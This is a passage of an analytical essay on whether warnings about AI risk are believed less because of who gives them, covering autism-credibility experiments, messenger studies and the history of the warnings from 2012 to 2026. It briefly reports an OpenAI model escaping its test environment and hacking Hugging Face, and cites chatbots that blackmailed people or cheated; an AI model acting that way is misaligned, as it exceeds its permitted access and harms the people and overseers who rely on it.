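A better study would recruit people who have not followed the debate, both autistic adults with a confirmed diagnosis and non-autistic adults of similar age, sex, ability and knowledge of computing. Researchers would give half of each group the argument for AI risk and the other half an unrelated text of equal length, then ask everyone to estimate the risk from AI immediately and again three months later. If autistic people are unusually receptive to the argument, it should change their estimates more than other people's. The researchers would need about 350 people in each of the four groups, or 1,400 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between those two effects. Bastan and colleagues' study of reasoning had 48 participants.

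The study should also include warnings whose truth the experimenters already know. Participants could read about unfamiliar dangers, only some of which turned out to be real, with the names changed so that nobody could recognise them. Suppose autistic participants worried about 60% of the real dangers and 30% of the false ones, while the others worried about 40% and 20%. The autistic participants would be more worried overall, but both groups would be twice as likely to worry about a real danger as about a false one. On this test, an autistic person's worry would be as good a guide as anyone else's. A lower ratio for autistic people than for others would support critics who want to discount their worry, while a higher one would support defenders who think unusual minds saw the danger first.

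## Whether listeners trust a warning less because of who gives it

Researchers can measure how much a speaker matters by having different people deliver the same message, or by telling listeners different things about one speaker. Psychologists have done this with autistic people, usually strangers talking about everyday things, and a few researchers have done it with messages about AI. No published experiment appears to have varied the neurodivergence of someone who warns about AI, so the claim that the public ignores the warnings because the speakers seem autistic is a guess.

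### Honest people who seem dishonest

In *Autistic Adults May Be Erroneously Perceived as Deceptive and Lacking Credibility*, Lim, Young and Brewer (2021) left people in a room with an envelope that supposedly held $20 and told them not to take it. An interviewer then asked them on camera whether they had. The final videos showed 30 autistic and 29 non-autistic adults, all of whom truthfully said no. The 1,410 viewers recruited online each watched one video, typically about two minutes long, and rated either how deceptive or how credible the person seemed.

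Viewers rated the autistic speakers 0.86 points higher than the others for deception on a scale from 2 to 12, 2.49 points lower for competence on a scale from 5 to 35, and 1.91 points lower for character on a scale from 6 to 42. The penalty was modest, at 5% to 9% of each scale's range. Viewers saw no clear difference in how caring the two groups were.

People can evidently react to a speaker's manner without knowing what they are reacting to. Of the viewers who judged deception, 28% mentioned the speaker's eyes as a reason. But the autistic speakers looked away only a little more than the others (35% of the time against 29%), which could be chance, and looking away did not predict who seemed deceptive. Trainee psychologists also watched the videos, without knowing anyone's diagnosis. The more strongly they suspected a disorder of any kind, the less competent the speaker seemed to ordinary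 viewers.

These speakers suffered a credibility deficit, since they were telling the truth and viewers believed them less than the others. Eye contact would have been a bad reason to doubt them. Lim and colleagues cite research that found no good evidence that any behaviour reliably indicates lying.

A difference in education might explain some of the gap in competence, however. The non-autistic speakers were all university students, and nobody recorded how much education the autistic speakers had.

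An interview about missing money also makes people suspicious. Lim and colleagues contrast their result with one by Maras and colleagues, who showed mock jurors videos of witnesses describing a staged first-aid incident. The jurors found the autistic witnesses as credible as the others, perhaps because nobody had a reason to lie. If suspicion matters in the same way for warnings about AI, an odd manner may reduce a researcher's credibility more among listeners who already suspect him of exaggerating to get a grant.

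### Watching and reading

In *Neurotypical Peers are Less Willing to Interact with Those with Autism* (2017), Sasson, Faso and colleagues used much shorter clips. They filmed 20 autistic and 20 non-autistic adults auditioning for an imaginary television show. The two groups were similar in age and IQ, and each included 17 men. 214 students judged ten seconds of each audition. Some saw the video with sound, and others had only the sound, the silent video, a still picture or a transcript.

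Averaged over ten questions, each scored from 0 to 3, the autistic speakers got 1.46 and the others 1.76, a big difference of about two standard deviations. Awkwardness contributed most to it. The students were also less keen to talk to the autistic speakers or sit next to them. But they rated the two groups about equally trustworthy, and there was no clear difference in their ratings of intelligence. A listener deciding whether to believe a warning presumably cares more about the speaker's trustworthiness and intelligence than about whether the speaker would be pleasant company.

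Among students who read the transcript, the gap between the groups shrank to 0.29 standard deviations, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. Sasson and colleagues conclude that style, rather than substance, causes the bad impression. There is good evidence that reading shrinks the gap, because the autistic speakers did significantly better on paper than on video, but weaker evidence that it removes the gap. With 20 speakers in each group, the study had less than a one in five chance of detecting a true gap of 0.29, and readers had only about 25 words to judge, from ten seconds of speech.

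Children may be harder to win over. *Seeing it in others versus doing it yourself* describes a study in which six- to nine-year-olds were less interested in befriending autistic children than other children, even when they knew them only from transcripts of their speech.

If adults do mostly react to style, the penalty should be smallest in essays, papers and books, where the AI-risk community has made much of its case. It would be larger on podcasts and in televised hearings, though a long podcast might give listeners time to get used to an unusual manner. Sasson and colleagues found that impressions did not improve when raters saw the same person ten times, but those raters were looking at photographs, not listening to someone explain an argument for two hours.

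Most of this research uses few speakers. *Sex differences in the first impressions made by girls and boys* notes that earlier studies typically had 40 speakers or fewer. *Camouflaging Intent, First Impressions, and Age of ASC Diagnosis* found that autistic men made a particularly poor impression on other men. This could matter in AI because the field is mostly male, but the finding was new and needs to be replicated.

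### Telling listeners about a diagnosis

After the first ratings, Lim and colleagues asked every viewer to suppose the person in the video was autistic and rate them again. The gap in perceived deception fell from 0.86 to 0.20 points and the gap in character from 1.91 to 0.48, and neither remaining gap was clearly different from zero. The autistic speakers still scored 1.57 points lower for competence. Lim and colleagues suspect their description of autism, which listed difficulties and restricted interests, led viewers to think about what autistic people cannot do.

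That would do little for someone who warns about AI, because listeners might stop suspecting him of lying and still think he didn't understand the subject.

The second ratings are also weaker evidence about disclosure than they seem, because viewers were supposed to imagine the non-autistic speakers as autistic too. The experiment therefore did not show how an autistic speaker who mentions his diagnosis would fare against a rival without one.

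*Disclosing an autism diagnosis improves ratings of candidate performance in employment interviews* reports a more encouraging result on competence, from mock job interviews. Observers' average rating of autistic candidates as "knowledgeable" was 1.95 when they had no information about a diagnosis and 3.29 when they saw the label. Adding an explanation of autism made no further difference (3.27). Ratings of confidence rose by about as much, from 1.54 to 2.98. The candidates' behaviour was the same in each case, so observers must have interpreted it differently. For instance, someone who pauses for a long time before answering may seem ignorant until the observer has another explanation.

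Kind ratings may not reflect what people really think, though. *Empathy and Interest Towards an Autistic Person* warns that observers may say nicer things after a disclosure because they feel they ought to. In *Participants Over-Estimate How Helpful They Are in a Two-Player Game Scenario*, people playing a computer game overestimated how much they had helped a partner who said he was autistic but was actually a computer program. According to *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, early evidence suggests that knowing about a diagnosis changes how non-autistic people see an autistic person, but not how other autistic people do.

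Disclosing autism might backfire when the speaker is warning about AI. In a job interview, disclosure gives observers an innocent explanation for an awkward manner. But a listener who has heard that autistic people are prone to fear AI could also attribute the warning to autism and dismiss it.

### Who delivers a message about AI

The closest thing to a proper messenger experiment on AI concerns its effects on the environment. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Four groups each read a short text, either favourable or unfavourable to AI, from either a scientist or a journalist, and the fifth read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

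The unfavourable text lowered the average rating by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 30.4 when it came from a journalist. The favourable text raised it by 20.4 and 20.7 points respectively. Brodeur and colleagues also measured many other opinions, and only one, a preference about refrigerators with AI, differed clearly by messenger. That one difference could easily be chance. They had registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes the lack of a difference elsewhere more credible, although the study is a working paper.

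However, this was a weak test of whether the source matters. The journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both groups of readers received a claim that came from scientists. Few people have strong feelings about either profession's views on computers' energy use, and nobody had told the readers that the scientist belonged to a strange subculture.

Attacking a messenger's credibility seems to affect persuasion more than replacing one respectable messenger with another. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), people discussed a mistaken belief with ChatGPT after some of them had read a short message implying that it was biased against their political party. ChatGPT had instructions to stay truthful, but the message made it 28% less successful at correcting the belief, though most of the effect of its arguments remained. The study is about a chatbot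 and party politics, so the figure would not apply to a human who warns about extinction. But it suggests that if critics tell people the AI-risk community is a cult, its arguments may persuade fewer of them, whether or not the charge is fair.

No published experiment appears to have compared how listeners respond to the same warning about catastrophe from a scientist, a company head, a campaigner and a religious leader. Existing tests are looser. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people used a dial to show their reaction to a script. In July, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

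In August the consultancy replaced the three men with an account of how an OpenAI model had escaped from its test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that risks which had sounded like scaremongering now seemed real. This fits the idea that people prefer evidence to a famous person's word. But the second script also differed in other ways, such as admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction and saying that AI was dehumanising people instead of making them stupid. Engagious did not assign people to the scripts at random and gives no figures for the effect.

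Other studies have the same problem, because the speaker and the words changed together. Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*, describes research by Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, who tested media items about AI on American and Dutch people. One reader pointed out that an article mostly about Stephen Hawking had performed unremarkably, while a television interview with a documentary-maker had done well. Fame may matter less than people think, or the documentary-maker may have had a better script. The AI professionals in Field's experiment liked Stuart Russell's text best of the four, which could be due to his reputation or his prose.

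Some audiences are also easier to persuade than others, whoever is speaking. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about the book that Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of the self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimate and none raised it. Newcomers may have relied more on the speakers, or they may have had more to learn. Everyone had chosen to attend and heard the same people, so the survey cannot distinguish the influence of the speakers from the influence of their arguments.

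In a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, the sources Americans trusted for guidance on AI safety included university researchers, international bodies and researchers at non-profits. One person in five trusted nobody. Campaigners have started paying popular video-makers, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that one sponsored episode of SciShow got 1.8 million views, though that figure doesn't measure how many viewers believed the message.

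### Disliking the speaker or disliking the message

A warning can fail because of its content. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a preprint, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children did best. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people read about a danger such as deepfakes or harmful chatbots, and stories about one victim raised concern slightly more than statistics did. An alignment researcher who gives percentages for extinction may therefore be choosing the least persuasive message, and an audience that ignores the researcher might also ignore a more charming speaker who said the same thing.

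People who reject the warnings often give reasons about AI itself. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* covers Americans who disagreed with a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, 9% thought people would keep it under control, and many thought other problems were more pressing. These answers are some evidence against the theory that people reject the warnings because of who gives them. But the respondents could be sincere and still mistaken about what influenced them, as the viewers who complained about eye contact seem to have been.

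One forum commenter suspected that "nerdy white men" were putting off people unlike themselves. Pollsters replied that women in their surveys expected more harm from AI than men did and were more likely to support a pause in its development. That makes it hard to argue that such speakers have left women unconcerned, though women might worry even more if someone else gave the warning.

Research on expert witnesses in court suggests that a speaker's sex can sometimes affect credibility. Lim and colleagues mention one study in which it did so only when the witness lacked warmth and competence. In another, credibility depended on whether the expert's sex matched the one usually associated with the field. If the second finding applies to computing, men who warn about AI may gain credibility from being men, which is the opposite of what the commenter feared.

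### An experiment on autism and AI warnings

A direct test would need many speakers, because a test with one autistic and one non-autistic speaker would show only which of those two people viewers found more convincing, however many viewers took part. Researchers might recruit 50 autistic and 50 non-autistic machine-learning researchers of similar age, sex and seniority, and film each of them reading the same two-minute argument for AI risk. Because the words would be identical, any difference in how convincing viewers found the two groups would have to come from how the speakers looked and sounded. A separate group of participants would only read the text.

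Before each video, the researchers would tell a random half of the viewers, with the speaker's consent, whether the speaker had a diagnosis. All viewers would estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe before and after watching, since a viewer may find someone awkward and still believe him. Because viewers might answer out of politeness, the researchers could also give each one a few dollars to divide between an AI safety charity and another cause. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups would take about 400 viewers in each, and more if speakers varied a lot.

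Every speaker should also record an argument that AI is safe. If viewers believed the autistic speakers less on both sides, autistic sceptics of AI risk would lose credibility too, and the penalty would not be specific to warnings. If viewers discounted only the warnings, that would suggest they had absorbed the stereotype of the autistic doomsayer. The introductions should also vary, with the speaker described to some viewers as a professor and to others as a campaigner. Most people in the autism studies had no credentials to mention, and a professorship at a well-known university might outweigh any awkwardness.

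Even a clear result would be an average over 100 people. To find out whether viewers would believe a particular guest, a television producer would do better to show some of them a recording of him.

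## How the warnings gained and lost credibility as the people giving them changed

Until someone runs an experiment like that, history is the best substitute. The core argument for AI risk has changed little since about 2008, but the people best known for making it have changed a lot. They were once the staff of a small charity, then an Oxford philosopher and a Turing Award winner, and by 2026 they included employees of the companies that build AI. The argument's reception improved a great deal over those years, which suggests that listeners were responding to more than the argument itself. But AI also became much more capable, which gave them a reason to change their minds whoever was speaking.

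### A donor's verdict in 2012

In 2012 the organisation best known for warning about AI was the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI. People kept asking GiveWell, a charity evaluator, what it thought of the institute. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, already took the danger seriously. He had written on GiveWell's blog in 2010 that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off, but that he didn't think the institute was a strong opportunity for a donor to do good.

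Karnofsky's full assessment, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), appeared on LessWrong and dealt with the argument first. The institute wanted to design a "Friendly" AI, meaning one whose goals fit what humans want. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% if anyone switched such a machine on, even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the case for its design. He reasoned that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

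Karnofsky also complained that the institute ignored a safer kind of AI. Google Maps compares routes and displays the best one, but the driver decides whether to take it, and the software has no reason to trick him. Karnofsky called such a program a tool, as opposed to an agent, which carries out the best plan itself. He thought very advanced AI could work as a tool too.

Neither objection depends on who worked at the institute, but a harsher part of the assessment does. A LessWrong member reposted that part as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*. Karnofsky thought the institute was too inclined to hire people who shared its preconceptions, and to take only their criticism seriously. He also thought its supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but had few achievements to show for it. He had enjoyed Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, but pointed out that someone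 can write enjoyable and accurate essays about basketball without being able to play. The institute had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

Karnofsky was deciding where donors should send money, so he had reason to assess the speakers, though this may look like an attack on them instead of the argument. If a neighbour says your roof leaks and offers to mend it, his record as a roofer matters a lot to whether you should hire him, but much less to whether the roof leaks.

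Karnofsky did hold one fact about the institute's standing against the argument itself: hardly any impressive people endorsed it. Supporters had tried to provide endorsements. In an exchange about the institute published by GiveWell (2011), Karnofsky was told that Moshe Looks, a Google developer, had said at a conference that people building AI should listen to Yudkowsky even if it annoyed them. This evidently wasn't enough for Karnofsky, who inferred that the experts knew of strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to state them.

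Karnofsky showed a draft to the institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, who generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never answered clearly in writing. Karnofsky counted this in the institute's favour. When Muehlhauser then listed recent improvements, one reader remarked that they all came from a beginner's guide to running non-profits. Another asked how likely it was that the institute, if it had ignored standard advice on management, had also ignored the basics when it disagreed with AI researchers. A habit of not consulting experts could affect both its management and its research, even though someone can be bad at accounts and good at theory.

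The best reply to Karnofsky's point about tools came from a systems administrator in the comments. He said he would often write a program that answered a question and then, once it had proved reliable, let it act with as little human input as possible. He turned his tools into agents because he didn't want to be bothered, and AI companies have since done the same with chatbots for much the same reason. The commenter wasn't famous, but readers didn't need to rely on his reputation, because anyone who has automated a chore can check his reasoning.

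### *Superintelligence* and the 2015 letter

Four years later, Karnofsky announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) that he had changed his mind. A longer Open Philanthropy document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, explains how.

The process began in 2013, when he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. He got the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the institute's concerns, or afraid that discussing them would make them seem unserious. These colleagues didn't necessarily have concrete reasons to think the danger wasn't real.

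Karnofsky skimmed Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before it came out in 2014. He thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful, and he expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it got a great deal of favourable attention. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky's friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. He found the published criticisms weak, and none of the AI researchers he read used his own argument about tools.

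A conference on AI risk followed in early 2015, along with an open letter on making AI beneficial. Karnofsky thought the letter was worded too broadly to count as an endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. But from what he heard about the conference, he concluded that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist. The experts had mostly not considered the arguments, so their silence was weak evidence about whether the arguments were sound.

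The reception of Bostrom's book is the closest this history comes to an experiment on whether the messenger matters, because a similar argument was received much better when Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, made it. His position may well have persuaded people to open the book. But their failure to find a strong objection was evidence about the argument, regardless of why they had read it. A respected speaker can therefore improve the evidence about an argument by getting experts to examine it.

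The strength of the evidence depends on how hard the researchers looked, and they were busy and may not have spent long on it. It also depends on Karnofsky's judgement that their criticisms were weak. By then he had a higher opinion of effective altruists in general, which he said made him more inclined to believe that arguments associated with them were carefully thought through. He also shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute. Karnofsky considered his changing social circle a relatively minor influence, though people sometimes misjudge how much their friends have influenced their opinions.

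AI had also changed. Excitement was growing about deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for success. Karnofsky came to think that reinforcement learning might make agents easier to build than tools, and that both methods made it very hard to see how a system reached its conclusions. These were reasons to drop his objection about tools regardless of what Bostrom had written.

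He concluded that no academic field contained the real experts on AI risk, and decided to be slower to treat a lack of expert endorsement as a sign that an argument is wrong. That seems right for subjects that no expert has studied, but it would be a bad rule for ideas that experts have examined and rejected, such as perpetual motion.

### Hinton and a single sentence

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton left Google, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, so nobody could plausibly say he didn't understand the technology. He said he used to think machines cleverer than people were decades away, but no longer thought so.

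Later that month the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, and so did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

By 2012 the Singularity Institute had published a great deal of argument but had almost no impressive endorsements. The 2023 statement on AI risk had many impressive signatories but gave no argument, so their names were the only reason it gave readers to believe it. Politicians plainly took notice, and that November the British government held an international summit on AI safety, attention that the institute could hardly have imagined in 2012.

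But ChatGPT had come out six months before the statement, and a senator who had watched a computer write a passable speech might have been ready to listen to someone much less distinguished than Hinton. The attention he received also drew complaints that others before him had gone unheard.

Famous signatories also add only limited credibility. In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, a 2025 article in the Atlantic, Wong argues that brief statements and open letters are easier to dismiss than long reports such as *AI 2027*, a forecast with data, appendices and rambling footnotes. Vice President J. D. Vance has said that he read it. Wong adds that by 2025 the evidence was also more plentiful and more worrying, so the presentation and the evidence again became stronger at the same time.

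### Four reviews of one book

In September 2025 the best-known warning again came from MIRI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, it will kill everybody. Reviewers differed greatly in how much they wrote about Yudkowsky and Soares themselves.

*The guru of the AI apocalypse* (Watkins, 2025), a New Statesman article, has 17 paragraphs, and only one sets out the argument of Yudkowsky's book. The others cover his burnout at 11, his 661,619-word Harry Potter story, his admirers, and the death of his younger brother in 2004. Watkins says that Yudkowsky is not a serious person and was never really writing about AI but "about and against death". Near the end, Watkins admits that he can't say whether AI will one day kill us all.

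His explanation also has trouble with his own report that Yudkowsky was at first ecstatic about superhuman AI. A man terrified of death has an excellent reason to want a machine that could make him immortal. Fear of death may explain why Yudkowsky found the subject so important, but not why he moved from hope to alarm.

Ball's *The end is nigh* (Spectator, 2025) gives two of its nine paragraphs to Yudkowsky's life and influence. In the first, Ball says that most people who scream that the sky is falling can safely be ignored, but he makes an exception for Yudkowsky because of his part in the origins of DeepMind and OpenAI. The second links Yudkowsky's fan fiction to less respectable admirers. The rest is about the book, which Ball found badly written. His main objection is that it never explains how we get from today's AI to one that no safeguard could stop.

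In her Asterisk review, *More Was Possible*, Collier calls herself a rationalist, and she too worries about superintelligence. About two of the review's roughly 20 paragraphs discuss the authors' careers and standing among other researchers. Her most important criticism is that their case needs AI to leap quickly from below human ability to far above it, which they hardly defend. If progress is gradual, people can learn from their mistakes with weaker systems. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments do not depend on a leap, but she disagrees.

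Collier also says that the authors can't change their minds. In 2006 Yudkowsky expected programmers to build an AI's mind by hand, and concluded that its values would go wrong. Companies now train AI systems on huge amounts of text instead, and he has reached the same conclusion. This is a criticism of the people, but unlike Watkins's it helps readers decide how far to trust them, because readers can't learn much about what has happened from someone who would reach the same conclusion regardless. The obvious defence is that superintelligence is dangerous however people build it. Collier anticipates this, and asks why the book then has a whole chapter on how companies train their systems.

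The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* (2025) deliberately sets the book's authors aside. The reviewer says that much could be said about Yudkowsky as a person, but that none of it is worth anyone's time if the human race is at stake. After a few lines of biography, the review examines three stated premises and two unstated ones. The reviewer accepts that a superintelligence with its own long-term goals could kill everyone, is undecided whether training could give it harmless goals, and finds no proof that waiting for clearer warning signs would be too dangerous. The reviewer still thinks that no company should be allowed to try to build one.

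Collier and The Argument's reviewer knew this debate well, which may be why they spent so little time on the authors. A general magazine has to explain who Yudkowsky is, and his life is more entertaining to read about than his premises. But reviewers could be hostile to the book without being hostile to him. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects to the book's unexamined premises and thought experiments. A reviewer for Arc strongly rejects the authors' hopes of re-engineering human beings, but says he wouldn't have written about the book if he thought dismissing it was wise.

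The charge of religion also came back in a better form, as an argument about evidence that people who believe the warnings can answer with evidence. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say it would be unfair to dismiss their opponents as religious leaders, but they compare their opponents' method with theology because, they argue, the theory makes no testable predictions about current AI systems. The book's supporting material lists cases in which chatbots blackmailed people, cheated or praised Hitler, as signs that AI has alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that humans do all of these things, so a theory that AI picks up human drives explains them better.

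People in the AI-risk community disagree about what sort of messenger they need. According to Scott Alexander's review of the book, moderates think cautious, normal-seeming people keep the community on good terms with universities, companies and governments. MIRI thinks the public is sick of careful phrasing and might rise up against AI if somebody put the case bluntly. Alexander notes that each side says what it honestly believes and also thinks its own message is better publicity.

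### Cults, networks and killings

Watkins calls the rationalists and their offshoots "an often racist cult". Political opponents have tended to focus their attacks on money instead. In October 2023 Politico reported that a billionaire's foundation was paying the salaries of a network of advisers who worked on AI policy in Congress and government agencies. Two years later David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulations that would suit it.

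Calling the community a cult implies that its members sincerely believe something foolish, while calling it a lobby implies that they may not believe what they say. The complaint about funding is partly true, since the community's donors pay for fellowships in Congress. A voter may reasonably want to know who pays the people who advise her senator. But the funding only explains why the senator heard the argument, and AI companies, which would mostly prefer the opposite advice, can pay for advisers too.

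The worst publicity came from the "Zizians", a small group that grew out of the edges of the rationalist community. Early in 2025 newspapers around the world reported that the American authorities had linked people in the group to several killings, including that of a border patrol agent in Vermont. Many reports introduced the group through its connection with rationalism and its ideas about AI. The association also reached people who had nothing to do with the killings. In his review of a book by two such men, Ball mentions the group's leader because the leader had taken inspiration from Yudkowsky's fan fiction.

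The group had fallen out with other rationalists years before, and in 2019 police arrested several of its members at a protest outside a rationalist retreat. That is a good reason not to treat them as representative of rationalists. But even a few killers would be a lot for a community of this size, and people may fairly ask whether it attracts troubled people or makes them worse. The answer would matter to anyone whose son wanted to move into a rationalist group house, but it has no bearing on whether a machine would resist being switched off.

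The damage from the coverage is hard to judge, because nobody appears to have polled the public about rationalists before and after it. Most people had probably never heard of them. Politico's September 2026 poll showed that people still worried about AI after the coverage. The harm may have been greater among journalists and officials, who are more likely to know what a rationalist is.

### Warnings from inside the companies

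By 2026 many of the people giving the warning were building the technology. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and for companies and countries to coordinate. Hinton and Bengio co-wrote a paper that month with, among others, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

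Insiders had expressed such fears before. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* (2025) quotes Altman, who said in 2023 that the worst case was "lights out for all of us", and Amodei, who in 2025 gave a 25% chance that things would go really badly. But 1,100 ordinary employees joined them in 2026. Their views are far from independent of one another, but they have the experience of building AI that critics used to say people with these fears lacked.

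That experience also brings a suspicion that nobody could have raised against the Singularity Institute. A company's warning can also serve as an advertisement. Strict safety rules may cost a large company little while keeping a small competitor out of the market, which was roughly Sacks's accusation. An agreement by everyone to slow down would also keep the leading company ahead.

Yudkowsky was warning about AI when his institute had a budget of about half a million dollars and no product, so the argument wasn't invented to sell chatbots. An executive could still repeat it for commercial reasons. Hinton is a better answer to the charge of commercial motives, since he had already left Google when he began to warn the public. Employees who own shares in their companies would also probably lose money if development slowed, unless investors thought an orderly industry was worth more.

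Another complaint is that people who really feared AI would refuse to build it. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky argues that progress would slow only slightly if everyone with such worries left the field, because the remaining developers would eagerly take their place. If he is right, an employee can consistently fear the technology and work on it. But people in many harmful trades have said that someone else would do the job if they didn't, and Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, has an interest in defending such work.

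The insiders' proposals help show whether they are sincere. A company that only wanted to weaken its competitors would ask for rules it already met. Amodei committed Anthropic to outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. These commitments are a more convincing sign of sincerity than another statement, because evaluators who are free to publish their findings could embarrass the company. The commitments would be less convincing if the companies chose the evaluators and could veto their reports.

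Companies on the other side have motives as well. Barnett and colleagues published their criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares on the website of their own AI company, Mechanize. They open by saying that critics think the company's work will destroy the world, and they would prefer those critics to be wrong. That motive doesn't affect whether their point about human and alien drives is correct.

### Messengers and events

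To measure how much the messengers mattered, a historian would want a period in which only the speakers or only AI changed. The publication of *Superintelligence* comes closest to a change in speakers alone, but Bostrom also wrote more clearly than MIRI had, and deep learning was advancing quickly as people read him.

The 2025 book comes closest to the second. Yudkowsky made much the same case in 2012, when his institute struggled to find a single impressive endorsement. In 2025, national magazines reviewed his book and Stephen Fry recommended it. This suggests that events did more for the argument's credibility than a change of speaker could. But Yudkowsky's own standing had also risen, as Ball's first paragraph shows, and Hinton and others had already made the subject respectable.

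The people giving the warnings also changed partly because of events. Hinton began to warn people because AI had improved faster than he expected. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether Hinton or the progress in AI led people to take the risk seriously. They might have overlooked the progress if he had said nothing, but it was also his reason for speaking.

The argument also changed somewhat. In MIRI's early version, programmers designed an AI's goals, whereas the 2025 book is about systems that companies train and nobody fully understands. Many researchers who now worry about AI have dropped the idea of a sudden leap in ability. The argument may therefore have been better received partly because it improved.

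No one measured the warnings' credibility in the same way throughout. The evidence for 2012 is mainly one donor's opinion, for 2023 it is the behaviour of newspapers and governments, and for 2025 it is a handful of reviews. No magazine asked reviewers about Yudkowsky in 2012, so they may have been unimpressed by him then too.

When Karnofsky wrote his assessment, his examples of artificial intelligence were Google Maps, Siri and a computer that had won a quiz show. Someone who thought the danger remote then, and took it seriously after the attack on Hugging Face, could have judged the evidence fairly both times. The change in reception therefore does not show that the early sceptics were prejudiced, or that later audiences were merely impressed by famous names. Karnofsky at least recorded his reasons for changing his mind. He put the reaction to *Superintelligence* first, followed by the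 progress of machine learning, his better opinion of effective altruists and the improvements at MIRI, but all of these had happened within about three years.
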